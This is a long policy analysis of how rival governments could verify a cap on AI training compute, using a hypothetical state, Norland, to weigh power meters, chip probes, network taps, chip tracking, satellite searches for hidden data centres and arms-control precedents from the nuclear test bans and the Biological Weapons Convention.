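With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, a compliant site would average one alarm every 1,000 days, so three in a month would need explaining. The cause could be innocent, since a site with an unusual but permitted routine might trigger the same alarm repeatedly.

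Sensors on individual chips make false alarms more frequent. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. If that rate held and the verifier attached probes to just 100 of the site's 16,000 chips, it would get about 11 false alarms an hour. The verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before raising an alarm, which Kimpson did not test.

### How close the tools are to use

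None of these experiments took place at a working data centre with thousands of chips. The tools have reached quite different stages.

| Tool | Furthest stage in these studies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter for a whole site | Simulation | Readings from a large site in operation |
| Current probe | Tests on a single chip | Many chips at once, with varied customer demand |
| Standard chip readings | Tests on up to eight chips together | Protection against false readings |
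| Taps on outside cables | Detailed design; other industries already use the main components | A complete working device |
| Taps on internal cables | Early research | A way to handle and analyse the traffic |
| Re-running samples | Exact reproduction on Nvidia chips; a pilot is under way | Tests against an operator who tries to cheat |
| Full signed logs | Some of the security features are already common | Chips that rival governments both trust |

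The device for outside cables may be the cheapest missing part to develop. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how the parts might fit together, with taps collecting evidence and isolated machines re-running random samples of it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online post about the same system, expresses the hope that critics will find flaws on paper before anyone attacks the system in a laboratory.

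Two companies are building pilots, and both would benefit if governments adopted this technology. Amodo is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. It also hosted the chip for both studies of supply current, so their results come from similar equipment at one supplier.

The start-up Lucid Computing is setting up a test site within a government-funded research institute, which it describes in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. The site will run live work for the institute's users, and the institute's own team will attack the monitoring tools. Lucid says it doesn't see the test plan in advance. According to Amodo, the team will publish its results even if they are negative. Lucid also offers researchers space at a commercial data centre in California, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes a single cabinet there and doesn't guarantee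 any AI chips. The European site should be more useful, because people with no stake in the product decide how to attack it.

In a small test, Kimpson applied two programs published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings. One detected all of the hidden training in a difficult set of runs, but it also classified every recording of a chip processing customers' prompts as training. The other rarely made that mistake but missed the hardest hidden run entirely. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, but a program that scored 97% in one laboratory became unreliable with another researcher's recordings, and conditions in a data centre would differ far more. A verifier should therefore expect to recalibrate these tools at every site.

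### Purpose, danger and other sites

All four kinds of evidence might indicate that Norland had kept its promise even while the site used a finished model to design the next one or to write practice answers for a model being trained elsewhere. These uses don't break the promise, because they don't train anything at the site. Power readings would be much the same whether the answers went to schools or to an army. The secured computer could read a sample of the answers, but computer code rarely shows what its owner intends to use it for.

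The instruments also would not show whether the model was dangerous. Re-running can confirm that the site uses the model Norland declared. If that model could already help someone build a weapon when its training ended, Norland could run it for years without breaking its pledge.

Each instrument also covers only the chips it is attached to, so none of them would detect training at an undeclared site.

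## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

If Norland has a fifty-first data centre that it never declared, inspectors can't visit it or meter its power until someone finds it. An inspector at a declared site is finished when the count matches the list, but a search for undeclared sites has no clear end because there is always another building to check.

Finding nothing is far more reassuring when the site in question would be large. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that Norland has a large hidden site. If its search would find such a site nine times out of ten and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%:

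(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011.

Suppose the rival also thinks there is a 10% chance of a small hidden site, which the same search would find only two times out of ten. Finding nothing would lower that chance only to about 8%. A large data centre is much easier to find because it needs more chips, gives off more heat, draws more power and employs more people.

### Following the chips

One way to search is to start at the factories, because very few can make AI chips. TSMC makes most of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 analysis by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that inspectors could therefore follow every new chip from fabrication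 through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. By default, the parties would refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory inspectors couldn't track. Secret factories are not a pressing worry, because a plant that can make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly today.

Inspectors would use these records to account for every chip. Suppose factories have shipped 2 million H100s to Norland. Inspectors confirm that 1.94 million are in declared data centres, and Norland has records of 45,000 that failed and were scrapped. The missing 15,000 are less than 1% of the total, but together they could reach Norland's cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six months. An owner could also report working chips as scrap, so inspectors would need to watch the 45,000 being destroyed.

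Nobody has kept such an account for the chips companies already own. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for traces in customs and payment records, such as a jump in chip imports that a country's declared data centres can't explain. Buyers can obscure these traces with shell companies, and chips from domestic factories never pass through customs. Chinese companies buy AI chips from Huawei, so a US-Chinese account would also have to cover production in China.

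For existing chips, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

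A million H100s would reach Norland's cap in about three days, so the bound alone is not very reassuring. But a million H100s in one place would be very hard to miss. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so a million would draw about 1,300 MW, comparable to the largest of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

The bound is also less firm than it looks, because "traced" here means that a chip's owner has been estimated, not that the chip has been found. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates starts from chipmakers' revenue, not serial numbers. Nvidia has disclosed that about half of its data centre revenue comes from a few very large customers, and Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because the lower figure didn't fit Meta's spending.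 A change of two percentage points is small for a market estimate, but on 10 million chips it would be 200,000 chips, which is more than most clusters a verifier would be looking for contain.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns the chips but not where they are, and its figure for China excludes smuggled chips. If Norland's government secretly took over chips that a local company openly owned, those chips would still count among the 15.7 million.

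The 20.2 million may also be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch often gives totals in that unit, including the 15 million in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). One of Google's newer chips, the TPUv7, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so there may be fewer than 20.2 million physical chips to find.

### Looking for buildings

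A verifier can also look for the buildings that house the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database describes how its analysts search satellite images for cooling units around a building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts searched images of the area, found a large patch of newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

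Cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site uses. Epoch's model used the number and width of the fans on seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the model gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

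Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch had identified held only 15% of the world's AI chips. That figure is out of date. TechSpot, a technology news site, dates it to November 2025. Epoch AI's database covered 13 sites at its launch, all in the United States, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimate for 3 December was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The 15% figure therefore reflects how few sites Epoch had studied more than how many were impossible to find.

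But Epoch finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and earlier research, and then checks many of them against local permits. A verifier looking for a secret site would not have these sources, because the state would try to keep such information from the public. The 99 sites in Epoch's data also average about 200 MW each, and Epoch warns that many sites below 100 MW may be missing.

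### How small a site can a search find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may fail below that. A 10 MW site releases its heat through cooling towers or large chiller plants, though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW, the facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

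Infrared images show the heat a data centre gives off, and Wasil and colleagues consider them promising for sites that look like something else. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites but need access to the airspace. Electricity records can reveal a building whose demand stays level day and night, as a data centre's usually does. However, smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and US officials have identified 137 such mines. A data centre that generates its own power may not appear in a utility's records.

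The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement of each method. The last column applies to all three methods when the owner deliberately hides the site.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Satellite images | Aerial images | Electricity records | Site deliberately hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Work | Work | Work | Partly work |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Work | Work | Partly work | Fail |
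| 1,000 | 1 MW | Fail | Partly work | Partly work | Fail |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The evidence for the satellite column is thin. It comes from one open study by Joshua Clymer, whose program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 MW, so the study has no results for sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Some larger sites could also escape notice. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Intelligence agencies, though, may find smaller sites than public researchers can.

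False alarms also limit a search. If a program examined 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 1,000 buildings. Combining images with electricity records would shorten the list, since fewer of these buildings would both look like a data centre and use power like one.

The satellite detection limit depends on a site's power, so sites below it will also be able to do more computing as chips improve. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, a 10 MW site will hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s.

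### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Someone who works at a hidden site can reveal it with one message. They only need to know the address and that the site has AI chips, because the verifier can check the address against Norland's declaration. Someone reporting a forbidden run at a declared site would need to know more.

Wasil and colleagues list what would encourage people to come forward: legal protection, rewards for information that proves true, secure anonymous channels, help with legal costs and jobs, and cooperation between countries to protect informants who cross borders. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a precedent. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016 over its misuse of customers' money, and three people who had exposed it later received $83 million.

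Those three had the protection of the government they were helping. A Norland engineer who exposed a secret state project might face a treason charge, so a reward would do little without a safe way to leave the country. The state could also block contact with the verifier. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly talk to employees in person. If inspectors routinely speak to everyone, a conversation doesn't mark anyone as an informant. But inspectors wouldn't know who worked at a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart also propose monitoring where AI researchers work, which might help if several specialists left declared companies and had no known new employer.

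An undeclared site is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If 200 people knew and each had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but fear or loyalty could keep a whole group silent.

Intelligence agencies can recruit staff, intercept messages and break into computers without Norland's consent. The distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building, so an agency listening from outside would probably learn more from what people say about the site than from its data connections. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have difficulty verifying what agencies report. A rival might be sure that a hidden site exists but unable to publish its evidence without exposing a source. A right to request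 challenge inspections would help, because the rival could name the building and inspectors could check it.

### Is computing too widely distributed to govern?

Some sceptics think none of this can work for long. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post about Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, describes them as believing that technological progress "can never be stopped". Ansari argues more specifically that better algorithms reduce the computing a violation needs, and that the concentration of chipmaking that makes control possible may not last. Meters built into chips might arrive too late, since they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Spreading work over many small sites also weakens any rule based on site size.

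Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. However, the remaining third of the 20.2 million total is still more than 6 million, and a violator might need only a small fraction of that.

Tracking new chips makes the search easier over time, which is a better reply to the sceptics. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the verifier only has to find chips that existed when the agreement began. These soon become a small share of the total because production is growing fast. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, by Epoch's estimate. Suppose a million H100-equivalents are missing from a world stock of 20 million. If the stock doubles every year and inspectors track every addition, the missing share falls from 5% to about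 0.6% in three years. Some hidden chips will also fail, and the owner will struggle to replace them.

How much this helps depends on the agreement. If Norland and its rival keep expanding their declared data centres, a secret project with old chips will fall further and further behind. But if they agree to stop making chips, the total stock stops growing and the missing share stays near 5%. And if the concern is a particular dangerous capability, the share hardly matters. Tracking would keep the hidden stock from growing, but with algorithms improving threefold a year, in two years the million missing chips could do what would take 9 million today.

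### Which promises a search can support

The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three possible training limits, assuming each H100 sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Norland's cap is 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose 10²⁴, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare use 10²⁷.

| H100s at the hidden site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
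|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 79 years | 790 years |

*Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But that figure holds only if nobody is hiding the site, and a state breaking a pause would try to hide it. The paper's full analysis accepts that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. A cautious negotiator should therefore start from 100,000, where physical searches still partly work and a project would need many staff and chips.

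A ban on very large hidden projects passes this test. Norland could promise to have no undeclared site above 100,000 H100-equivalents, and its rival could become fairly confident, though not certain, that it was true. Norland's cap of 10²⁶ FLOP is a borderline case. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would have a reasonable chance of escaping detection by satellite, but it would have to stay secret for more than nine months to exceed the cap, which would give informants and intelligence agencies time to discover it.

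Searching for undeclared data centres is not enough to enforce a ban that small clusters could break. A thousand chips could pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month, in a building that uses about as much cooling as a supermarket. Scher and colleagues also want to monitor every cluster above 16 H100s, and no satellite could find one that small. Their plan therefore depends on moving chips into monitored buildings and tracking new ones from the factory. A state that had already hidden a few thousand chips could break the ban with little risk of detection.

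Even a ban on very large projects protects against a given capability only temporarily. At the same threefold rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips a month to train now would take about 11,000 chips a month in two years. The rival could still be fairly confident that Norland had no hidden site with 100,000 chips, but Norland would no longer need a site that large to train the model.

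## What checking reveals besides compliance

An inspector who counts the chips in one of Norland's data centres also sees how the halls are laid out, which doors have guards and how many machines are idle. A rival could use that knowledge to compete with Norland's companies or to attack the building. Norland might therefore refuse an inspection even if it was keeping its promise.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented many agreements that would have benefited both sides. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. They find this incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Their own explanation, a trade-off between transparency and security, has four steps:

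1. A state will accept an agreement only if it is likely enough to catch the other side cheating. This sets a minimum level of access.
2. Access that exposes cheating also exposes other things, such as weak defences or the location of important equipment.
3. If inspectors learn enough, their government may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. This sets a maximum level of access that the inspected state can safely allow.
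4. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible, even if both sides want restraint.

Invented numbers show where the minimum comes from. Norland is considering a secret project with a 10% chance of success. Success would be worth 60 units more to Norland than having no agreement, and the attempt costs 1, so cheating has an expected value of 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The agreement is worth up to 10 units more than having none. In the model, Norland loses those 10 units if the project succeeds, because success is immediately obvious, or if it fails and the rival detects the attempt. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating doesn't pay as long as

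10 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*) ≥ 5, which means *d* ≥ 0.44.

The rival therefore needs at least a 44% chance of catching an attempt. If Norland can safely allow only enough access for a 35% chance, the two can't agree. They could if the agreement were worth 14 units, which would lower the minimum to 29%, or if someone found a less revealing way to inspect.

In the main version of the model, only one state can arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both can. The model also leaves out false alarms. Frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, because an honest state might be punished anyway.

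### Refusal without guilt

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq repeatedly kept weapons inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam's fear for his own safety. The office that concealed weapons work also ran his bodyguard, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

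An AI agreement that treats every refusal as a breach could lead to the same mistake. Negotiators could reduce the risk by letting a host that refuses one kind of access offer another, such as records in place of a visit.

A state may also want to hide weakness. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called "a dangerously low level". If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. A government that had exaggerated its AI capacity would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

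These cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but not how often it does. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not show what share of the races the trade-off caused. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) treats whether adversaries are willing to negotiate as a question that comes before how to share evidence safely. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) likewise consider the main obstacles to nuclear verification political, both at home and abroad. Less revealing inspections would help only governments that already wanted an agreement.

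### Missile silos, fermenters and AI clusters

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how much access inspectors need. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors are likely to see.

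Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. Missiles also had few uses, so watching them revealed little besides compliance.

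A fermenter is much harder to check. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out that it can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. The factory around it may also contain valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, which Daley blames partly on ordinary political disputes, including one over export controls.

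| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do armies and industry use it? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes | Narrowly | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Nuclear fuel plants | No | Narrowly | Intensive inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Widely | Limits that each state checked through its own intelligence |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Widely | A ban with serious verification problems |

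Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone". Of the 24 technologies they studied, five fell into it, and states had failed to agree on limits for almost all of those five. They expect military AI to fall into it too, because its purpose is hidden in code that states will not want to show a rival. They suggest regulating what states do with such technologies instead, though others could then respond only after the damage was done.

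Vaynman and Volpe's forecast applies less well to a cap on training. Their study excluded components such as microprocessors, and Norland's cap covers every run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so inspectors have to tell a large run from a small one. That is much easier than telling a military model from a civilian one. Daley places AI clusters between silos and fermenters, since a large cluster is easy to see but the same chips may serve shops, laboratories and spies. The difficulty with a cap like Norland's is therefore mostly disclosure, which Vaynman and Volpe consider severe but manageable. A ban on military uses of AI would remain in the dead zone.

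### What a cluster gives away

Daley lists four things a monitor could learn from a cluster besides the size of a run: how quickly the state could mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, which sites support national-security work, and how a laboratory organises its development of new models. The table applies this list to Norland.

| What inspectors ask for | What it shows about the cap | What else a rival could learn |
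|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and wiring | How large a run the site could support | How quickly Norland could put all its chips to work on one urgent project |
| Hours of use | Whether enough chip-hours are missing for a forbidden run | How much spare capacity Norland has, and when |
| Repair and outage logs | Whether missing chips really failed | Which parts fail most often, and so where sabotage would do most harm |
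| Job records | The size of each run | How many experiments come before a large run |
| Customer invoices | Whether the declared work was real | Which halls serve the army or the intelligence services |

Job sizes can be revealing even if nobody sees the code. Suppose Norland's site runs 60 jobs on 100 chips each in January, six jobs on 1,000 chips each in February, and one job on all 16,000 chips from 1 March. A rival could guess that the engineers tried about 60 ideas, kept six and settled on one, and would know how long each stage took. If 5,000 chips suddenly stopped serving their usual customers during a border crisis but stayed busy, the rival would have a good idea which chips the army could use.

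Disclosure can also benefit the inspected state. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology. But the officials also valued inspections, Vaynman and Volpe found, as a way to show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb. That gave Moscow less reason to attack. Norland might similarly be glad for a nervous rival to see that Norland's spare chips were idle.

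### Better analysis and what it can infer

Daley accepts that better technology can ease the trade-off by replacing a visitor with a sensor that records far less, but argues that the analysis that finds a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking compliance data. A series of summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers, it might show when the next model is due. A rival can also store the data and analyse it years later with better tools, so Norland has to consider what rivals could learn with future systems as well as present ones.

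This could make negotiations harder as the tools improve. Norland fears what a rival could infer from its data, so it supplies less. The rival then becomes less certain that Norland is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival country demand stronger proof, which requires the access that Norland feared.

Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is to require that evidence of compliance be technically separable from everything else. The inspected state must also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they happen to see wouldn't be enough. He wants the technical body to test how much information leaks when someone repeats a query or combines the answers with other data. He cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but thinks no one has shown that a whole monitoring system could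 withstand a hostile state.

A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its technical body would pass everything it received or generated, including monitoring data and inspection results, to the United States and China. Each government could then reach its own conclusions without trusting the body's judgement, but would also accumulate the other's records.

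Daley's argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how much a rival would gain. Some of what he fears would happen even without an agreement, because anyone can study satellite images and job advertisements. Norland's concern should be how much more the compliance data would reveal. Better tools could reduce this if they let inspectors reach the same confidence with less data.

### Managed access and yes-or-no answers

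The simplest way to reveal less is to measure less, but this weakens the check. A power meter reveals little about the work inside a building. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), however, the meter sets only a loose limit on hidden computing, and a verifier who re-runs declared work to tighten that limit also reads the data the work used.

Managed access lets inspectors in under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. In the next round it proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides came to see the risk to their secrets as mild, and signed the treaty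 in 1987.

Inspectors under that treaty also used a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the same detector to show that AI lacks a comparable instrument, one that can reveal that a model will do harm. To check a training cap, inspectors need only measure the amount of computing.

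Norland could use managed access to keep a hall of 2,000 H100s closed for military work. Inspectors would confirm the number of chips and check that no fast cables connected the hall to the others. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, the hall would need about four years to reach Norland's cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the cap expires after two years. Fifty such halls would hold 100,000 chips and could reach the cap in a month if they worked together, so the agreement would have to limit the national total. Managed access would fail under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, because a single closed hall could reach it in about two weeks.

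Yes-or-no answers reveal even less. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from Lucid Computing that checks whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, and reports only yes or no. In cryptography, a "zero-knowledge" proof lets a verifier confirm that a claim is true without learning anything else about the hidden data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores whether AI systems could prove claims about confidential data this way.

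Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot together if the rival chooses the questions. If it asks whether a training run is above one size, then another, ten answers could place the run in one of 1,024 size bands. The parties should therefore fix the question and the schedule in advance. A fixed question such as "Is this run above the cap?" reveals very little if the answer is always no.

A yes-or-no answer that indicates a breach also gives investigators no details to follow up. To clear up a false alarm, Norland would have to reveal records and samples of its work. Yes-or-no answers therefore suit the long periods when nothing seems wrong, but the parties still need an agreed way to widen access after an alarm.

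### The Nvidia dispute and jointly examined devices

A host may also distrust the monitoring device itself. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained such functions, though American lawmakers had suggested them for AI chips. According to Free Times, China still cites the episode to explain its scepticism about Western verification technology.

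The suspected tracker and shutdown switch carry different risks. A tracker could confirm that a chip is where Norland's register lists it, but it would also give a rival a map of targets. A shutdown switch is a means of enforcement, and a rival that controlled it could stop much of Norland's AI industry in a crisis, so Norland would be safer with a meter that had no switch. Baker and colleagues urge caution with monitoring tools that can also enforce, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

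Nvidia's denial was also hard for outsiders to confirm, because a modern AI chip has billions of transistors in which a designer could hide a function. Baker and colleagues say that checking whether a chip's scanned layout matches its stated design is an unsolved research problem.

A separate meter or network tap is far simpler, so both sides could examine it thoroughly. They might agree on a public design, have the rival build 200 copies, and let Norland choose 20 at random to take apart. If the rival had altered 20 of the 200, Norland would have about an 89% chance of picking at least one, though it would also have to recognise the alteration. Seals would then protect the installed devices from tampering by Norland.

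The Nvidia dispute was about functions that US lawmakers had proposed for chips sold to China, without any agreement between the two countries, so it doesn't show that China would reject such a device. Joint design would remove that grievance, but it would do little for monitoring features inside AI chips until someone can check the chips themselves.

### Analysis in a jointly guarded facility

Inspectors can answer some questions only by using the material Norland most wants to protect. They can't test a model for dangerous abilities without running it, or confirm a disputed training record without the code and data. To keep such tests confidential, Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters" that both sides could physically secure. Norland would bring its files to the cluster, and only the result of an approved test would leave.

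This safeguard goes further than the others because the machines can examine everything while the rival's staff see almost nothing. After an alarm, the parties could approve a more detailed test without giving the rival a copy of the model. The building should probably be in Norland, so that the files never leave the country, with guards from the rival to prevent tampering.

But the cluster would put Norland's most valuable secrets in one place, beside people who work for its rival. A test program could also hide stolen data in a long report, so the parties would need to keep results short and in a fixed format. Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as an unfinished task. They also warn that verification without adequate restraint could concentrate information and power.

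A neutral organisation could run the facility. Coe and Vaynman think a third-party monitor could in principle avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. But both governments would have to believe that the monitor was impartial and that the other side's spies couldn't infiltrate it. They have reason to doubt this, because the CIA penetrated the inspections in Iraq.

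Norland may not need such a facility for its training cap. Managed access and a simple, jointly examined meter could provide much of the evidence without exposing any model's weights. A limit on what models can do would be more likely to need one, because few governments would let a rival test their models outside a building they helped guard.

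## The order of pledges, notices and inspections in arms control

Even if Norland and its rival both trusted the inspectors and devices, they would have to decide whether the promise or the checks came first. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to settle this in their first negotiations on nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority with powers of inspection and offered to give up its bombs once the authority was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that governments first ban the bomb, then destroy existing stocks within three months and arrange inspections later. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union. Neither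 side gave way, and both had hydrogen bombs by the time they signed their first treaty on nuclear testing in 1963.

### Pledges without checks

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats discussed a permanent ban. They signed no agreement and arranged no inspections. Each relied on its own aircraft to collect debris from explosions in the air, and on seismographs, which could miss small explosions underground. The terms were also loose, and the United States did not count as tests the dozens of tiny secret experiments it carried out during the pause, which released almost no nuclear energy.

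The pause lasted nearly three years. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) attributes its end to pressure for new tests on both sides. A detected violation was not the cause. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing, exploded a bomb two days later, and set off more than 50 in about two months. The United States began its own series in response two weeks after the first Soviet test, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty*. In 1962 the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, a record according to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

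A test series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been getting ready during the pause. Even perfect monitoring for explosions would have shown full compliance until the last day. An AI pause would have the same weakness if Norland could keep buying chips and preparing data to use when the pause ended.

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and meant it to be permanent. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, but the treaty gives nobody a right to inspect. The United States had abandoned its own biological weapons in 1969 without asking for anything in return.

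The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, partly under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

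Members tried to add checks later. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the Soviet Union left its weapons programme out of its reports. Talks on a binding protocol, which would have allowed visits, began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Writing in War on the Rocks, Daley mentions disagreements about commercial confidentiality and defensive research, besides the dispute over export controls. The order of events probably made agreement harder, because every member had already made the promise and those who wanted inspections had little left to offer in exchange.

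### Promises limited to what others could see

By early 1963 the main dispute over a complete test ban was how many inspections to allow. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. It asked for seven visits a year, down from about 20 in 1961, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The Soviet Union regarded such visits as espionage, according to another encyclopedia entry, *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*. The two sides also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could veto inspections.

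Daley points out in War on the Rocks that neither number came from a technical expert. Both were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. If seismographs had recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in a year and one was a test, three visits chosen at random would have had a 4% chance of reaching it, and seven a 10% chance. Good intelligence about which tremor to visit would have helped far more than four extra visits.

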